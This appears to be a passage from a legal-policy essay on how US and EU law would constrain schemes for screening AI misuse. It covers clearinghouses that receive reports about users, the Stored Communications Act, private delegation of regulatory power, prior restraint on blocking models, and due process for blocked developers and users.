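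The leading case on clearinghouses is *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), which concerns NCMEC, the body that receives platforms' reports of child abuse images. AOL's filter matched one of the four images attached to an email to a known abuse image. AOL forwarded the email and all its attachments, and an NCMEC analyst opened everything. The federal appeals court in Denver, in an opinion by now-Justice Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity because federal law gave it special duties and powers, and that even if it were private, it had acted as the government's agent. The court also held that the analyst had conducted a search by looking at more than AOL had. Ackerman still lost because courts accepted that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

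A clearinghouse that received compulsory reports about AI users would look much like NCMEC, even if it called itself a non-profit. Its analysts could safely read a passage that a developer's reviewer had already read, since repeating a private search normally doesn't violate the Constitution. The law is less clear when only software has flagged the conversation. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit required a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had decided similar cases the other way. A classifier's flag is weaker evidence than a matched image, so the clearinghouse should require a person at the developer to read a conversation before referring it.

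Courts have generally treated a platform's scanning as private when the law requires the platform to report what it finds but doesn't require it to scan. Monitoring by AI developers would be harder to classify as private if the law required it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required some drug tests of railway workers and authorised others. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the results.

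The Court then upheld the railway tests as a reasonable safety measure, so a court could also uphold compulsory monitoring of AI traffic. But in 2001 it rejected a public hospital's practice of testing pregnant patients for cocaine and giving the results to the police. A court would be more likely to uphold a monitoring law that aimed mainly to stop attacks and sent only the most serious cases to prosecutors.

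Users' rights in data that a company holds have recently grown stronger. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police conduct a search when they compel Google to hand over the location data of phones near a crime (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Conversations with a chatbot often reveal more than a phone's location, so the same reasoning may protect them, but the Court did not decide that question.

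#### What a developer may disclose

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies may disclose voluntarily. A company that offers the public a communication service, or remote storage and processing, may not generally reveal the contents of its users' communications. The exceptions most relevant to misuse screening are:

- the user's consent;
- a good-faith belief that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure to the government without delay;
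- protection of the company's own rights or property;
- reports of child sexual abuse to NCMEC.

It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots, because Congress wrote it for email and rented computers. If it does, its emergency exception would have allowed OpenAI to make a report in the Tumbler Ridge case only if the company believed that someone was in danger. Even then, the exception would not have required a report.

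The Act sets looser limits on sharing records that reveal no content. A company may give a customer's name or card number to a private organisation, but it needs a reason listed in the Act to give it to the government. A private clearinghouse could therefore collect the scrambled phone numbers in the earlier design more easily than a federal office could. Sharing the label "possible ransomware preparation" is riskier, because the Act defines contents to include information about a message's meaning. Developers could reduce the risk by getting clear consent to this sharing in their terms of use, and Congress could remove it with a specific exception.

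#### A user in Munich

If the researcher works in Munich, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects her even when the developer is American. A developer can probably justify screening its own service as a "legitimate interest", but would find it harder to justify a shared list of suspects. The GDPR allows organisations to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. Lawyers can dispute whether this rule covers an unproven suspicion.

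The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a German credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if banks drew strongly on it when deciding on loans. A clearinghouse's match could also count as an automated decision if developers closed accounts mainly because of it. The researcher could then demand that a person look at her case and hear her side.

US and EU law could also conflict. Under the GDPR, an order from a foreign court or agency does not by itself justify handing over a European's data. Transfers are easier to justify in life-threatening emergencies, but a general US duty to report suspicious users could force a developer to break one law to comply with the other. An EU clearinghouse with its own legal mandate could hold the European entries, have people review the matches, and send US authorities only confirmed, urgent cases.

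### How much power may a private body hold?

Congress may let private groups help regulate an industry, but it may not hand them the government's power outright. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with the miners, set hours and wages for everyone else in the business. Four years later it accepted a coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a government agency made the final decision. That much is settled, but judges still disagree about how closely an agency must supervise private groups when they enforce rules rather than write them.

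Alpine Securities, a small brokerage, raised that question when FINRA tried to expel it in an expedited proceeding. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a later review would come too late. The ruling was preliminary and applied only to Alpine. It did not stop the proceeding or limit FINRA's other powers. The third judge would have gone further against FINRA. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

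In 2020 Congress authorised a private organisation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the FTC's supervision. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that the FTC had too little control because it could only approve or reject the rules. Congress then let the FTC change the rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the Authority's power to write rules but still objected to its enforcement power, because it could investigate and sue people without the FTC's permission. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the amended law, partly because the FTC could use its new power over the rules to limit enforcement.

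In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' rulings and told both courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided. That decision approved a telephone subsidy scheme with a private administrator because the federal agency made the decisions. It supports letting private bodies calculate and advise, but it did not settle how far they may prosecute.

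SAFA, the developers' planned standards body, would have no delegation problem, because developers could legally ignore it. Hassabis's body would have that problem as soon as it could block a release. A government agency would need the power to rewrite the body's tests and to review any block before it took effect. The model might be dangerous during that review, so the agency should issue any emergency suspension itself, on the private body's advice.

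Private auditors raise fewer legal doubts if they only report what they find. The proposed FRONTIER Act would have independent verification organisations review developers' work (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Dean Ball's scheme would give the auditor more power, because the auditor's certificate would stop a hospital from suing the developer. The hospital could argue that a private company had taken away its right to compensation. The government's answer would be stronger if an agency approved the auditor's standards and confirmed each certificate.

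### Is blocking a model censorship?

Under settled law, the government can rarely justify a prior restraint. Whether an order against an AI model restrains speech at all depends on what the order forbids, and most of that question has been argued but not settled.

The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion protected source code as speech. Publishing model weights is harder to defend on that ground, although a developer could argue that releasing them communicates research.

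The nearest precedent for restricting a chatbot's answers is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. Banning a chatbot from giving the same explanation would raise a similar issue, but it's unclear whose speech the answer would be. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

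When a model breaks into a hospital's server, that is conduct rather than speech, and the law can forbid it as it forbids burglary. An order restricting a model's ability to break into computers would therefore be easier to defend than one that banned a subject of conversation.

Calling an arrangement voluntary doesn't protect officials who use threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them for their cooperation and mentioned its power to recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban books. Officials may still try to persuade a developer. But if they threaten a developer with export controls to make it block lawful answers, the developer could cite *Bantam Books*, provided a court accepts the answers as speech.

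*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) sets the procedure for government licensing of speech. A film censor had to decide quickly, and to keep a film off the screen it had to go to court and prove its case. The court then had to rule promptly. The earlier design for delaying a release, with 14 days for the agency and then a judge, follows the same pattern, so it would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge even if courts later decided that models are speech.

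### What does a blocked developer or user deserve?

The Constitution guarantees due process when the government takes away liberty or property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

*Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) shows what due process requires when officials cite national security. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it before the order, but that it had no right to see classified material.

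Anthropic could have made a similar argument, since it had received only verbal evidence before the Fable 5 directive. The government could have replied that an emergency justifies acting before holding a hearing. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a developer could mainly argue that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Lau and colleagues report that Legion LegalTech sued over the controls. When the department lifted them, it reserved the right to reconsider. A developer would have a weaker claim over an unreleased model than over a product already on sale.

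A user whom Anthropic rejects can rely only on her contract and consumer law, because due process does not bind a private company. She would have a stronger due process claim if she lost three accounts because a government clearinghouse had put her on a list. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon found the appeal process for the no-fly list inadequate because it did not tell travellers whether they were on the list, or why. Losing access to a chatbot is less serious than losing the ability to fly, but a security tester may lose her living.

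The independent panel in the earlier design would meet most of these requirements if she also received notice and a summary of the evidence. If notice could warn a real attacker, the clearinghouse could delay it for a fixed period with a judge's approval. A judge or a cleared lawyer could examine any classified evidence on her behalf.

### The price of state direction

Most of these limits tighten as the state takes more control.

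| | Developers cooperate voluntarily | Officials press them to cooperate | A law requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the search private? | Yes | Less certain, the more officials direct it | Probably not, if the law requires monitoring |
| Must an agency supervise the private body? | No | No, unless it gains legal power | Yes |
| What is a blocked user owed? | What her contract promises | Perhaps more, if officials caused the block | Notice, reasons and an appeal, if she loses a protected interest |
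| What happens to a developer that refuses? | Nothing | It risks retaliation, which may be unlawful | Fines or suspension |

Antitrust law could limit a hybrid body that industry controls without active government supervision. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), dentists who controlled a state board had told other businesses to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court denied the board antitrust immunity because the state had not actively supervised it. Private developers who agree on restrictions among themselves face a greater antitrust risk, whereas a federal statute can authorise the same restrictions and put an agency in charge of them.

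The US government often uses hybrid arrangements. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department announced on 3 December that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI. Yet the department's memo cites the controls in the voluntary White House accord as guidance for industry. Companies may therefore treat those promises as duties, although Congress has never debated them and no statute gives anyone a right of appeal.

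A voluntary clearinghouse could start with few legal safeguards, but the least careful developer could refuse to join. Congress could require that developer to take part, but it would then have to provide a supervising agency, limits on searches and a way to appeal.
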